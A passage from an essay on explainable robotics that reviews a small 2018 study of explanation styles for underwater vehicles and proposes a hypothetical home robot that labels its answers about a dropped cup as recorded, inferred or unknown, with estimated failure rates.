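*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), a later study by the same group, tested different styles of answer on 21 people who worked with underwater vehicles. It uses "soundness" to mean the amount of detail, not certainty. Participants rated their understanding of what the vehicle was doing on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.14 for those who got all the possible reasons in brief, 5.57 for those who got all the reasons in detail, and 5.19 for those who got only the most likely reason in detail. In one scenario, the most likely reason changed as data came in, so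 a system that had given only one reason seemed to contradict its earlier answer.

Each group had only seven people, all experts, and they rated their own understanding without taking a test. The explanations came from an expert who watched mission recordings and described aloud what the vehicle was doing. "High confidence" therefore means that the expert's account fits the data well, not that it matches the vehicle's own reasoning.

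Some users also told the researchers informally that words such as "likely" could reduce their confidence in the system, and the researchers concluded that such words may not suit high-risk work. But users should be less confident in a reason that has only a 50% chance of being right. A robot can be both complete and sound if it gives its uncertain reasons briefly and labels them as uncertain.

### An illustration: four questions about a dropped cup

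This design is hypothetical and untested. A home robot drops a full cup on the way to the sofa, and its owner asks four questions. The robot starts each answer with one of three labels. "Recorded" means the answer is in the robot's log, "inferred" means a program worked it out from the log, and "unknown" means the robot has no information to answer with.

| Question | Label | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
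| What happened? | Recorded | "The cup left my gripper while I was carrying it. I had no command to let go." | Force readings and the list of commands |
| Why did it slip? | Inferred | "Probably because my grip was too weak for a full cup." | The cup's weight and the grip force, compared with those in earlier drops |
| Was the cup wet? | Unknown | "I can't detect water on a cup." | A list of the robot's sensors |
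| Can you bring me another full cup? | Inferred | "Probably, but I fail about one time in four." | Past success rates for each step |

The robot calculates the last answer the same way the dancing robot does. Suppose it has picked up cups successfully 95% of the time, carried full ones without dropping them 80% of the time, and set them down safely 98% of the time. Its estimated chance of completing all three steps is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98, or about 74%. If the 80% comes from 16 successes in 20 attempts, one more success raises that rate only to 81%, so one good trip gives the owner little reason to conclude that the problem has gone away.

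The owner can use each label differently. The recorded answer shows that the robot can detect a drop, so the owner could set it up to send an alert when one happens in another room. The inferred cause is worth testing, for example by asking for a half-full cup. The unknown answer means the robot won't notice a wet cup, so the owner should dry the cups. A failure rate of one in four may be acceptable for water in a plastic cup, but not for hot soup.

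As with admissions of ignorance, ordinary software, not a language model, should choose the labels based on where each answer comes from. The software could also use fixed templates for the answers, so that no model drops the word "probably" when rewording them.

The owner would still need to learn that "recorded" doesn't mean "true". The reconnaissance robot with the faulty camera could accurately report that it had detected no gunmen, even with gunmen in the room. The labels might also make the robot seem more self-aware than it is, much as confidence figures made people feel they understood the reconnaissance robot.

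A test of the design should therefore compare what people let the robot carry when they see the labels and when they don't. It should also include people who don't ask the fourth question. An owner who thinks the spill was a one-off has no reason to ask it, so the robot should mention its failure rate whenever it offers to fetch another full cup.
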